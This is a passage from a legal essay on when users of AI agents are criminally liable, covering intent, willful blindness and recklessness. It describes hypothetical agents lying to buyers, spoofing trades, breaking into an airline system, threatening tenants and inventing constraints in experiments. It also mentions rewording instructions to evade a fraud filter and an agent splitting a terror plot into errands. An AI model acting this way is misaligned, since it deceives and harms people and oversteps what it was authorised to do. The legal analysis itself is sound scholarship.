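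The Model Penal Code is more lenient, since it gives a defense to someone who completely and voluntarily abandons an attempt. But giving up because the risk of getting caught has risen does not count as voluntary, so White's worries about surveillance would have disqualified him from this defense.

None of these rules makes a user guilty if they never intended a crime, and such a user has nothing to withdraw from. If a user was already guilty when the agent sent the false message, stopping the agent the next day does not undo the completed fraud.

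### Hallevy's "perpetration via another"

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, applied the doctrine to AI in a 2010 article that proposed three models of liability. In the first, perpetration via another, the AI system takes the place of the child or the mentally incapable person, and the human behind it, who may be the programmer or the user, is the perpetrator. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) compares this to an owner ordering a dog to attack somebody. Hallevy's examples include a programmer who writes software to make a factory robot burn down the factory at night, and a user who orders a robot servant to assault any intruder.

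These cases are easy for the model because the human wanted exactly what the machine did. A critic might object that if an AI system is like the dog, "perpetration via another" is just the tool argument renamed, and that if the system is more like the child, it can do things nobody ordered, which the model doesn't cover.

Hallevy accepted that the first model does not suit a system that commits an offense on the basis of its own experience, or software that nobody designed for the offense, and he offered his other two models for some of those cases. The law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch later used the term "Hard AI Crime" for harm by an AI system that no one can trace to a sufficiently culpable human. Krook's example of a user who typed "make me lots of money" and got a pyramid scheme is this kind of case. Hallevy's first model does not make this user liable, which is right as long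 as it remains a model of *perpetration* and the user perpetrated nothing.

The innocent-agent doctrine determines whether the programmer, the user or both are guilty, a question the model also leaves open. Each is guilty only if that person caused the conduct and had the required fault. If both meet these conditions, a court can convict both.

### The Random Darknet Shopper

In 2014 a Swiss art group called !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper to buy items on the darknet, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Each week the program spent up to $100 in bitcoin on a random item from a market called Agora and had it sent to an art gallery in St. Gallen, which put it on display. The purchases included counterfeit sneakers, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

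Domagoj Smoljo, one of the artists, told the *Guardian* that the group was responsible for everything the bot did because the group had executed the code. In January 2015, as the exhibition ended, the St. Gallen prosecutors seized the work. About three months later they returned everything except the ecstasy, which they destroyed, and dropped the case against the artists and the gallery. According to the artists, the prosecutors accepted that possessing the pills was a reasonable way to provoke public debate and that interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the pills.

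The case is weak authority for the claim that nobody is guilty when a robot buys drugs, although people often cite it as an example. No court ruled on anything, and the prosecutors did not excuse the artists because the bot had chosen the pills. The case also involved human conduct unrelated to the software, since the gallery kept ten pills on show for weeks while everyone knew what they were.

A court that considered only the purchase would have found the artists' mental state hard to classify. They had not asked for ecstasy, and would presumably have been content with sneakers every week. But they arranged for random purchases in a market full of drugs, and a drug purchase would have improved the work. They came close to wanting *some* illegal purchase, with the details left to chance, whereas Catherine Michael's intention was far more specific.

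### Whether the doctrine can carry recklessness

Nothing in the *Model Penal Code* limits section 2.06(2)(a) to intentional crimes, although most of the classic cases involve someone who intended the harm. For the many offenses that require only recklessness, recklessness is the "kind of culpability that is sufficient" under that section. The treatise on vLex lists only one further requirement, that the defendant cause the innocent person's conduct.

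The English definition and the federal statute are narrower, because the defendant must cause the conduct intentionally or willfully. Still, a person can intend the conduct and be reckless about something else. For example, recklessness is enough for the English offense of making false statements to investors. If a company director has an unwitting assistant read investors a statement whose figures the director suspects are wrong, the director intends the statement to go out and is reckless about its truth. The doctrine can cover that combination. If the director instead asks the assistant to "keep investors happy", and the assistant makes up figures, the director did not intend that statement, and calling the assistant an instrument would stretch the term considerably.

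An AI agent's user will usually be closer to the second director, because the user asks for an outcome and the software composes the statements. The cases do not settle whether such a user intends the statements. A court might say that the user intended the agent to make statements of that general kind, and then consider whether the user was reckless about their truth. It might equally say that intending "some statements" is not specific enough.

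When an offense consists of causing a result, a prosecutor can avoid the problem by relying on the user's own act instead of the innocent-agent doctrine. In England, for example, a person commits criminal damage by recklessly damaging another's property. Suppose a user puts an agent in charge of the heating in a rented workshop, knowing that it may turn the heat off in a frost to save money. It does so, and the landlord's pipes burst. The user's act of handing over the controls caused the damage, and the user knew of the risk at the time.

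### People whom the agent hires

AI agents can also put people in the position of the servant with the medicine. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people. In February 2026, one agent asked for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Some users have called the site a scam, and many of its listings are trivial, but an agent with a payment card can also hire people through ordinary labor platforms.

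In Krook's example of a serious case, a user gets an agent to organize a terrorist attack. The agent splits the plan into small jobs and gives each to a different person. One buys fertilizer and another buys a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event is taking place or buy tickets to it. Each job is lawful, and a person who does only one of them might not suspect anything.

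These workers fit the doctrine far better than the agent does. Colorado's statute, which PocketLaw reproduces, defines an "innocent person" to include someone who is unaware of "the defendant's criminal purpose". If the user had dealt with the workers personally, the doctrine would clearly apply. Using software as an intermediary should make no difference, because the user still had the criminal purpose and still caused innocent people to act. This produces an odd result in a Model Penal Code state, where section 2.06(2)(a) easily covers the errands people run because of the agent's messages but is hard to apply to the messages themselves, because software is not a person.

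A worker who realizes what the job is for stops being an innocent agent. The High Court of Australia said in *Pinkstone* that such a person may be the perpetrator and the one behind them an accessory. Krook thinks a worker who suspects a crime and takes a "don't ask questions" approach might also have the necessary fault. The user who planned the crime remains liable, since both English and American federal law allow a court to punish an accessory as a principal. If the person who answers the advertisement is a police officer, *Pinkstone* suggests that the officer's acts would not count as the user's, and the prosecutor might then have to charge an attempt.

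All of this assumes a guilty user. If the user asked only for money and the AI agent devised the scheme, neither the user nor the many workers who carried it out may have known about it. Those workers would be innocent, but they would not be innocent agents under the doctrine, because no one with a guilty mind was using them.

### The first phone seller

The first of the four phone sellers told the agent only to sell all the phones by Friday, but knew that the batteries were worn and wanted buyers to hear and believe that they were new. The agent is not guilty of any offence, but the seller caused its messages by starting it and giving it the account. The seller also meant to profit from the deception, which is dishonest by any ordinary standard. If those facts are proved, the seller is guilty of fraud by false representation, whether the court calls the agent a tool or an innocent instrument.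 The American federal charge is, if anything, simpler, because the wire fraud statute expressly covers a person who "causes" a message to be transmitted as part of a scheme to defraud.

It is no defense that the instruction did not mention batteries. People who use innocent agents do not usually explain the plan to them. Catherine Michael concealed her plan as part of the crime by telling the nurse that the laudanum was medicine.

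The first seller is guilty only if the instruction was a means of getting the lie told, which requires at least a belief that the agent might tell it. Wanting the lie is not enough. A nephew who books his rich uncle on an ordinary flight, hoping it will crash, is not a murderer if it does, because he could not seriously regard the booking as a way of causing the crash. A seller who would merely have been pleased to learn of a lie is in a similar position.

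That has to be proved, and the instruction "sell them all by Friday" is weak evidence. A prosecutor would look for an earlier draft from which the seller had deleted "be honest about the batteries", or a message in which the seller told a friend that the agent would say whatever it took. Without such evidence, a jury would have trouble telling this seller from the fourth, who never considered that the agent might say anything untrue.

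## Intent, knowledge and willful blindness in open-ended instructions

Suppose a user types "make me money, whatever it takes", and the agent makes the money by fraud. The instruction literally covers fraud, but most people who say "whatever it takes" are asking for effort. A criminal court has to determine what this user had in mind at the time.

### Aiming at a crime and being sure of one

Purpose, which the *Model Penal Code* treats as a person's conscious object, does not depend on the odds of success. In the textbook *Criminal Law*, Herring (2020) concludes that a man who acts in order to kill a woman intends to kill her even if he thinks he will probably fail. Similarly, a user who starts an agent in order to have it defraud customers has that purpose even if they half expect the agent to refuse. A user who wants only the money also has a purpose, but it does not include every method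 the agent might find.

Under the Code, a person can know that a result will follow, meaning he is practically certain of it, without aiming at it. English law covers similar cases by defining intention more broadly. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intent if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

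The House of Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction because the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. If serious harm was not the defendant's aim, a jury may find that he intended it only if the harm was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, added that "intent" need not mean exactly the same thing in every crime, so the test may not apply to fraud in the same way as to murder.

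An open-ended instruction can meet this test if its target leaves only one way to succeed. Suppose a user's agent controls the heating in a rented workshop, and during a long, hard frost the user tells it to "get this month's heating bill to zero, whatever it takes". The agent can do that only by leaving the heat off, and a user who knows that the pipes are full of water may be sure that they will burst. A jury could then find that the user intended the damage, even though the user wanted only a small bill. If the instruction is only to reduce the bill, the agent has other options and the damage is no longer certain.

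"Make me money" leaves the agent many options. It might trade shares, sell T-shirts, cheat, or achieve nothing, so hardly anyone who types those words could be practically certain that a crime would follow. More users would have been at risk under *Hyam*, a 1970s murder case in which the House of Lords upheld a conviction after the trial judge had told the jury that foresight of a high probability was enough for intent. The Lords have since abandoned that standard.

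Some statutes require purpose, and under those even knowledge may not be enough. Just Security contrasts two American prosecutions over services that criminals had used. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that their practices were illegal, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. At Backpage, a classified-advertising site, staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers, and a jury convicted three executives. A user who runs an agent is closer to the crime than either company was, but the same sort of evidence would count. If a user rewrites an agent's instructions so that a marketplace's fraud filter stops catching its messages, a jury can infer that the user wanted the fraud to work.

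### Accepting crime as a fallback

Some users would prefer to profit honestly but have decided to commit fraud if they can't. This is conditional intent, which section 2.02(6) of the Code treats as purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A user who tells an agent to copy a rival's customer files only if the rival agrees has set a condition that removes the harm. Telling the agent to copy them only if the user's company is going to miss its target does not remove the harm, because the files would still be taken without the rival's agreement.

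The US Supreme Court took a similar position on federal law in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacking case. The federal carjacking statute required an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm. Holloway's accomplice testified that they had planned to take cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Seven justices held that this conditional intent was enough. Justice Thomas dissented, objecting that the statute does not define intent and that the federal criminal code, unlike some state codes, has no general provision extending intent to cover conditional intent.

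A user who thinks the agent might break the law, but hopes it won't, has not decided that it should. Awareness of that risk is a matter of recklessness, not intent. Yet this user may type exactly the same words as a user with conditional intent, who has decided that the agent should lie if honest selling fails. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that the agent stops halfway, reports that honest selling will miss the target, and asks whether it should lie. The user with conditional intent decided this before the run began. The other user might also say yes, but would be making that decision only when asked.

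English courts have struggled to keep foresight and intent apart, even since *R v Jogee* separated them. *Speculative leap in inferring conditional intent*, a note on the 2022 murder case *R v BHV*, argues that the Court of Appeal blurred the two again by letting a charge proceed on thin evidence that the defendant had formed any conditional intent. Courts will be tempted to do the same with AI agents, because "whatever it takes" sounds like a decision to break the law if necessary. The instruction is better evidence of such a decision if the user has given it to the agent three times before and seen it end in fraud each time.

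### How specific the crime must be

Many users of a powerful agent could truthfully say that they thought it might do "something dodgy". English cases on accessories, people who help another person commit a crime, suggest that this is too vague for a conviction. In a case summarized in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*, a man supplied cutting equipment that thieves used to break into a bank. He could not have been convicted if he had known only that "some illegal venture" was planned. It was enough that he knew the thieves planned a crime of that type, even if he didn't know the details.

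A supplier may also have several crimes in mind. In *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), the defendant had guided a car carrying terrorists to a pub without knowing what form the attack would take. The court held it was enough that the bombing was one of several offenses the terrorists were likely to commit. Parliament later created separate offenses of encouraging or assisting crime, one of which covers a person who believes that one or more of several offenses will follow. According to a judgment published by The National Archives, that offense resembles the rule in *Maxwell*, and the newer offenses can apply even if nobody commits the crime.

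These rules are about helping other people, and an AI agent is not a person, so a court could use them only as a guide. They also specify how precisely the defendant must have pictured the crime, not whether the defendant intended it. Within those limits, they apply fairly well to AI agents. A user who decides that the agent may lie to buyers or break into a rival's account, whichever works, cannot use the open choice as a defense. The user also need not have foreseen which buyer would hear the lie, or in what words. But a user who expected at worst aggressive advertising did not intend a break-in.

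### Willful blindness

A user can also avoid finding out what the agent is doing. The modern American test for this kind of willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him the design was copied. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American retailer's supplier.

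SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging infringement. The Supreme Court borrowed willful blindness from criminal law and named two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, which the justices rejected as too weak on both requirements. They still upheld the verdict, because they could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to claim ignorance later.

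Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Unlike *Global-Tech*, the Code does not require any steps to avoid the truth. A user who carries on while nearly sure that the agent is lying therefore has knowledge under the Code but might not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*. New Jersey went further by putting awareness of a high probability into its statutory definition of knowledge, as Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* shows.

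Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not enlarge a statute because two states of mind seem equally bad. He doubted that they always are, since a defense lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying may be less blameworthy than one who knowingly presents the lie. He also complained that the Court appeared to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. His doubt about equal blame has some force when applied to users of AI agents, who nearly always have respectable reasons for not reading everything. But the doctrine requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth, which answers much of this objection.

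### Silenced alerts and missing logs

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a struggling hospital that uses an agent to assign billing codes and invoice the federal government. The hospital instructs the agent to maximize receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts assigning false codes that raise the bills. Peterson and Nolette correctly conclude that, on these facts, nobody at the hospital committed health care fraud "knowingly and willfully".

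Now add a billing manager who receives an alert whenever a code does not match the patient's file. If the manager checks twenty alerts, finds that nearly all are real overcharges, and then switches off both the alerts and the log, the case closely fits *Global-Tech*, because the manager believes that more overcharges are very likely and has taken a step to avoid seeing them. If the manager checks twenty, finds nineteen false alarms and mutes the remaining alerts, the manager lacks that belief. A manager who never opens the alerts may be very bad at the job, but has not formed a suspicion and then avoided confirming it, unless someone can show that the manager left the alerts unread after guessing what they contained.

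The question of willful blindness can also arise earlier, when a user decides whether to keep logs. Choosing a setting that keeps no records isn't enough by itself, since the user may want to protect patients' privacy or save on storage. But it may be willful blindness to turn the log off the day after a colleague asks about the bills.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), would extend the doctrine. They suggest that courts may infer the required fault when people deliberately decline to use available tests of how an opaque system behaves under stress. This is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*. A firm that skips the tests usually suspects only that something might be wrong, which is the "known risk" standard that the Supreme Court rejected. Skipping a test because the last one showed the agent committing fraud would be willful blindness, but skipping it to meet a deadline is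 better evidence of recklessness or negligence.

### The second phone seller

The second phone seller read some of the agent's messages, suspected from them that the agent was lying about the batteries, and did not read the rest. Suppose the seller read those messages on Tuesday.

In England the seller's knowledge is easy to establish, because the *Fraud Act 2006* covers a person who knows that a statement "might be" untrue or misleading. A seller who suspects that a statement is untrue or misleading knows that it might be, so the prosecutor does not need to prove willful blindness. A jury would still have to find that the seller was dishonest and intended to gain by the statements. Letting doubtful claims continue because the phones are selling would be strong evidence of both.

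Wire fraud in the United States requires an intent to defraud, so the prosecutor has more to prove. The seller's suspicion must amount to a belief that the agent was very probably lying, and under *Global-Tech* the seller must also have acted deliberately to avoid confirming it. Closing the message window to avoid finding out would probably qualify, because one of the appeals-court decisions the opinion draws on describes intentionally failing to investigate as deliberate ignorance. Closing it for an unrelated reason would not. Willful blindness establishes only knowledge, so the jury must still infer the intent to deceive from the seller's readiness to profit from the lies.

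In both countries, the seller's suspicion on Tuesday cannot make them guilty of messages the agent sent on Monday. For later messages, the prosecutor must show that the seller did something after becoming suspicious, such as adding more phones to the stock list or extending the agent's access to the account. A seller who did so is guilty in England if the jury finds the dishonesty and intention just described. In the United States, the jury must also find that the seller stopped reading in order not to know. If the seller only left the agent running, the case depends on whether the law imposed a duty to stop it.

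### Borrowing the agent's intent

An agent that writes out a plan to deceive and then follows it appears to intend to deceive. If a court could impute that intent to the user (treat it as the user's own), the court could skip most of the inquiry into the user's state of mind.

Peterson and Nolette's other hypothetical, in an article that Mondaq has republished, is a good test. A small trading firm uses an agent to trade when its human traders are unavailable. The firm trains it to maximize returns and programs it to obey federal securities laws. Unknown to the firm, the agent's legal material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress expressly outlawed spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept. Spoofers do this to create a false impression of supply or demand. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great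 deal of it. (The ban they cite applies to futures and similar markets, so the firm had better be trading those.)

The outdated law matters less than it seems. A human trader who honestly believed spoofing was legal could still be guilty of knowingly spoofing, because "knowingly" normally refers to knowledge of the facts, not the law. The mistake would matter only if the offense required the defendant to know the conduct was unlawful, as offenses that use the word "willfully" often do. The people at the firm would also have known just as little about the orders if the agent had had the current Code and ignored it.

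The intent to cancel matters much more, because traders lawfully cancel orders all day, and an order is a spoof only if the trader meant to cancel it when placing it. In Peterson and Nolette's hypothetical, that plan exists only in the software. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer build software to place large orders and cancel them. A jury convicted him of spoofing in 2015 because the plan to cancel was his, even though the software placed the orders. If a court imputed the agent's plan to the owner of the firm in the hypothetical, even an owner who had told the agent to obey the law would face the same felony charge as Coscia, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

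Gervais and Nay offer the best theoretical support for imputation, though they do not want to convict that owner. They take a functional view, on which legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. Contract law binds people to what their words reasonably convey, even if they were secretly joking. Criminal courts infer intent from conduct and attribute employees' states of mind to companies. Gervais and Nay also ran experiments to show that agents behave in ways that would lead courts to infer intent in a human. In 50 trials, an agent assigned to build software met missing components, blocked permissions and other failures. It sometimes gave up but never switched goals. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

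Extending this view to a user's guilt confuses inference with imputation. When a jury infers intent from conduct, it is trying to work out what the defendant was thinking, and the defendant can answer that the inference is wrong. If intent is imputed, that answer is irrelevant. The law does impute employees' intent to companies, but a company cannot go to prison, and the imputation does not make every manager guilty as well. Peterson and Nolette point to American decisions holding that due process generally forbids imprisoning someone without proof of "personal blameworthiness", which requires more than having been in charge of the wrongdoer.

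Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They call criminal law the harder problem, reject attributing guilt to the machine, and use their experiments as evidence of what people who deploy such systems can be taken to know, which is a sounder use. An agent's written plan to deceive may show that the user's instruction invited deception, or that the user read the plan and carried on, but it cannot show that a user who never saw the plan shared it.

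Refusing to impute intent to the user has a drawback. Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, using AI might confer immunity. They propose judging people who use AI by objective standards of conduct, which would change what a prosecutor has to prove without attributing to users an intention they did not have.

### Approval after the fact

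A user who gives an agent an instruction on Monday may learn on Thursday that it lied on Wednesday, and approve. In private law, a person can ratify an agent's unauthorized contract and be bound by it from the start. Criminal law has no equivalent, because the user's fault must coincide with the user's own act, which here is Monday's instruction. The trial judge in *Woollin* likewise told the jury to ask whether the father intended serious harm "at the time that he threw him".

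The user's approval on Thursday can still be evidence of whether there was a plan. "Nice work, just as we planned" suggests there was one, while "I can't believe that worked" suggests there wasn't, even if the user sounds pleased.

Keeping the money may be a separate offense. In England, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 punishes people who use or possess property that they know or suspect to be the benefit of criminal conduct, which the Act defines as conduct that constitutes an offense. But if the user had no guilty mind on Monday or Wednesday, and no one else was involved, the money may not have come from fraud. The prosecutor would then have to find another offense in what the user did after learning the truth. The buyers could sue for their money either way.

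## Recklessness: which risks the user must have seen and ignored

A user may know that an agent might commit a crime without wanting the crime or being sure it will happen. Recklessness covers that state of mind, and many offenses require no more than that. Almost everyone who runs an AI agent knows that agents sometimes go wrong, so if that knowledge alone counted as recklessness, most users whose agents misbehaved would be guilty. But hardly anyone would be guilty under a test that required the user to foresee the exact misdeed.

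### The Model Penal Code test

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would act. Whether the deviation is gross depends on the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about.

The Model Penal Code's text does not make clear what the defendant must be aware of. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, an essay from 2003, reads the official commentary as requiring awareness that the risk is substantial, but not that it is unjustifiable. Suppose a user thinks, "There's a fair chance my agent will lie to somebody, but I have rent to pay." On this reading, the user has the awareness the Code requires, and a jury can reject the user's opinion that needing rent money justifies the risk.

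Lawyers disagree about how large a risk must be to count as substantial. The threshold could be fixed, and Simons uses 5% as an illustration. Or it could vary with the harm, so that a 1% chance of killing someone is substantial but a chance of injuring someone must reach 10%. The commentary does not settle the matter, though one footnote suggests that smaller risks might be enough if the defendant had no pretense of a justification for taking them.

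In *People v. Hall* (2000), a reckless manslaughter case against a skier, the Colorado Supreme Court held that whether a risk is substantial depends on both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. A lower court had upheld the dismissal of the charge because skiing too fast for the conditions did not make a death "at least more likely than not" (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2024). In a passage that Simons quotes, the supreme court responded that someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at another person's head and pulls the trigger creates a substantial risk of death, although the odds are no better than one in six. A fairly high chance of a very minor harm, however, is probably not a substantial risk. By that reasoning, if an agent that reorders a patient's heart medicine and an agent that lists used phones make mistakes equally often, only the first might carry a substantial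 risk.

Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on what the user hoped to achieve and whether there was a safer way to achieve it. A charity that uses an agent to find beds for people during a flood can justify risks that a ticket scalper cannot. The "gross deviation" requirement excludes ordinary carelessness and makes other people's habits relevant. The more common it is for law-abiding people to leave their agents running overnight, the harder it is to call that a gross deviation. Common practice is not conclusive, though, since a jury may think that many people are taking a risk they shouldn't.

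Some users know that agents misbehave but are convinced that theirs won't. Simons points out that courts have disagreed about people who see a risk and wrongly decide it is tiny. A New York man believed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab the person harmlessly. He put three knives and a hatchet into his victim's chest, and the victim died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, because he might have failed to perceive the risk. In Texas, by contrast, a court upheld a reckless manslaughter verdict against a man who had competed with his victim to see whether the victim could flip open a knife before he could draw a loaded gun. That court apparently thought it didn't matter whether the defendant had considered the danger minimal.

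A user who adds "never lie to a customer" to the instruction, and assumes this will keep the agent honest, is a much milder version of the man in New York. It matters how confident the user is. *Beyond Belief*, an article about how criminal law treats beliefs, argues that the reasonableness of a belief does not show how firmly the person held it. A user who is 90% sure that the agent will be honest may have good grounds for that belief, but is also aware of a 10% chance that it won't be.

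### From *Cunningham* to *R v G*

English judges have changed their minds more than once about whether a defendant must have seen the risk. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a thief tore a gas meter off a wall to get the money inside, and the escaping gas made a woman next door ill. The offense required him to have acted "maliciously", which the court held meant either intending the particular kind of harm that occurred or foreseeing that it might occur and taking the risk anyway.

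The "particular kind of harm" can be broad. In *R v Savage* (1991), the House of Lords considered unlawful wounding, for which a defendant need only have foreseen some physical harm to somebody, however minor, but must actually have foreseen it. In a second case heard at the same time, a father had injured his baby son, and the trial judge had told the jury it was enough that he "should have foreseen" some harm. The Court of Appeal had quashed the wounding convictions because jurors would naturally take those words to mean that he ought to have foreseen it.

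In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords had removed the need for foresight in criminal damage cases. Under the *Caldwell* test, someone who created an obvious risk of damage was reckless if they saw the risk and carried on, or if they never thought about it.

That test lasted until *R v G* (2003). The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a page of case reports, describes how two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it, causing about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realized the fire might spread. Following *Caldwell*, the judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable man would have realized and to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

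The House of Lords allowed the boys' appeals and abandoned the *Caldwell* test. The judges accepted that a person who genuinely fails to notice a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but did not think anyone should be convicted of a serious crime for either failing. Under *G*, a person is reckless about a circumstance if they are aware of a risk that it exists or will exist, and about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur. Taking the risk must also be unreasonable in the circumstances known to them.

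A user who gave no thought to an obvious danger would have been reckless under *Caldwell* but is not under *G*. Intoxication is an exception under both English law and the Model Penal Code, so a user who starts an agent while drunk cannot rely on having missed a risk they would have noticed sober.

The *G* test sets no minimum size for the risk, but some legal systems do, and the minimum can vary between offenses in the same system. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, South Australia requires awareness of a "substantial risk" for its offenses of recklessly causing harm, but for acts endangering life the defendant must know that the act is "likely" to endanger life. A user who knowingly runs a small risk might therefore be reckless under English law but not under South Australian law.

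The U.S. Constitution sometimes requires at least recklessness for a conviction. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he didn't know, and a Colorado jury convicted him of stalking without having to find that he understood how the messages would come across. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court vacated the decision upholding his conviction. It held that the First Amendment bars a state from punishing threats unless the speaker had some understanding that they were threatening. Recklessness is enough, which according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* means that the speaker is aware that others could regard the statements as threatening violence and makes them anyway.

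The *Counterman* rule assumes a speaker who knows what he has said. Suppose a landlord has an agent chase late rent, and it tells a tenant that people who don't pay get hurt. If the landlord has not read the message, he cannot be aware of how the tenant might take it. The prosecutor would have to show that he was aware the agent might send such a message, perhaps because it had already threatened another tenant. Courts have not decided whether that would satisfy *Counterman*. But under that case, a state clearly cannot convict the landlord of making threats merely because a reasonable person would have expected the agent to make them.

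### How closely the user must have pictured the harm

Knowing that agents make mistakes cannot be enough to make a user reckless. Simons gives the example of a driver distracted by a cell phone, who undoubtedly knows that distraction can cause accidents. If such general knowledge made people reckless about the particular accidents they caused, many or even most cases of negligence would become recklessness.

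The user who asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon might have known that the agent sometimes books the wrong date. That knowledge does not make the user reckless about the intrusion when the agent guesses a password and searches an airline's staff system, because booking the wrong date is a different kind of mistake.

Knowing that an agent might break some law is incriminating, but it is not enough to show recklessness. Suppose a shopkeeper sees a headline about an agent that "gets its owners into legal trouble", doesn't read the article, and tells the agent to collect some unpaid invoices. The agent then threatens a customer with violence. The shopkeeper had a warning, but the trouble in the headline might have concerned copyright or tax. The Code refers to a risk that "the material element" exists or will result, and "legal trouble" is not an element of making threats. As with the accessories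 in *Maxwell*, the defendant must have had some idea of the type of crime.

Sometimes a user who expects some unlawful outcome can tell from the setting what it might be. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) discuss a version of the Random Darknet Shopper in which the artists took unreasonable risks but did not intend the program to buy drugs. They would hold the artists liable if the offense required only recklessness or negligence, because the artists did not restrict what the program could buy and released it where "some unlawful outcome" was highly probable. In a market full of drugs, an artist who was aware of that probability would almost certainly have known that the program might buy drugs. But Lagioia and Sartor also assume that the artists did not foresee the offense, though they could have done so with diligence. On that assumption, the artists were negligent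 at most, under both the Code and *G*.

The best reading of the Code and the English cases is that the user must have foreseen the type of harm the offense covers, but doesn't have to have foreseen the particular victim or how the harm would happen. Simons describes a Colorado case in which a drunk driver named Deskins crashed into a car with several children inside. Deskins didn't know they were there, but the court found enough evidence of reckless child abuse because he had disregarded the risk that there would be children in any of the cars on the road that night. Likewise, a user who knows that an agent may well deceive buyers doesn't have to foresee which buyer it will deceive or what lie it will tell.

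It isn't always obvious which type of harm the user must have foreseen. Suppose an agent runs the sprinklers in its user's garden, and the user knows that it sometimes drowns the plants. One night it floods a neighbor's cellar. The English offense of criminal damage covers property belonging to another, so a user who foresaw only the loss of their own plants was not reckless about the neighbor's property. Foreseeing that water would run onto the neighbor's flower beds would probably be enough, although a flooded cellar costs far more. *Savage* similarly allows a conviction for wounding when the defendant foresaw only a minor injury.

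A user trying a new agent may have no idea what it will do. Simons cites the view that people who know they have little idea how large a risk is may already be aware of a substantial risk, at least if they realize it could well be substantial. That view is persuasive for a user who connects an untested agent to a client's bank account. But if courts applied it to every new product, they would come close to treating ignorance of a risk as awareness of it.

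### Knowledge that never comes to mind

Suppose a user reads in March that agents of a certain kind commit a crime in one of every 2,000 tasks. In June the user gives such an agent a task without thinking of that figure, though they could have repeated it if asked. The Code requires *conscious* disregard, and *G* requires awareness, so on a literal reading the user was not reckless.

A strict reading also has problems, which Simons illustrates with a hypothetical burglar who breaks into a building well after dark, under a law that requires recklessness about whether it is night. The burglar may never have thought about the time of day, yet it would be strange to acquit him for that reason. One solution is to ask what the defendant would have concluded after a moment's thought. Simons sees its appeal but warns that it partly erases the distinction between people who noticed a risk and people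 who should have.

In *R v Parker* (1977), a man in a temper broke a public telephone by slamming down the receiver, and said that he had not thought about damaging it. The English Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because he had closed his mind to an obvious risk. Creating a separate category for people who fail to think would not help much. Glanville Williams's *The unresolved problem of recklessness* (1988) describes a proposed definition of "heedlessness" as *Caldwell* under another name.

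The user's knowledge is less immediate than the burglar's. The burglar can see that it is dark, and the man in the telephone booth had the receiver in his hand, but the user would have to recall a number from three months earlier. A court that follows *G* should acquit a user who honestly did not think of the number.

But a jury does not have to believe a user who claims never to have thought of the risk. A prosecutor might produce a message from June in which the user joked that the agent would get them both arrested, or show that a warning appeared at the start of every run. A user who set a low spending limit because of the March report would find it hard to claim to have forgotten it, although the limit might help to show that they took the risk seriously.

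### One task or a year of tasks

Now suppose that the user does have the figure in mind. The user gives the agent 10 tasks a week, or 520 a year, and each carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a criminal act, independently of the others. The chance of getting through the year without one is (1 − 1/2000)^520, or about 77%. The chance of at least one criminal act is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/2000)^520 ≈ 0.23,

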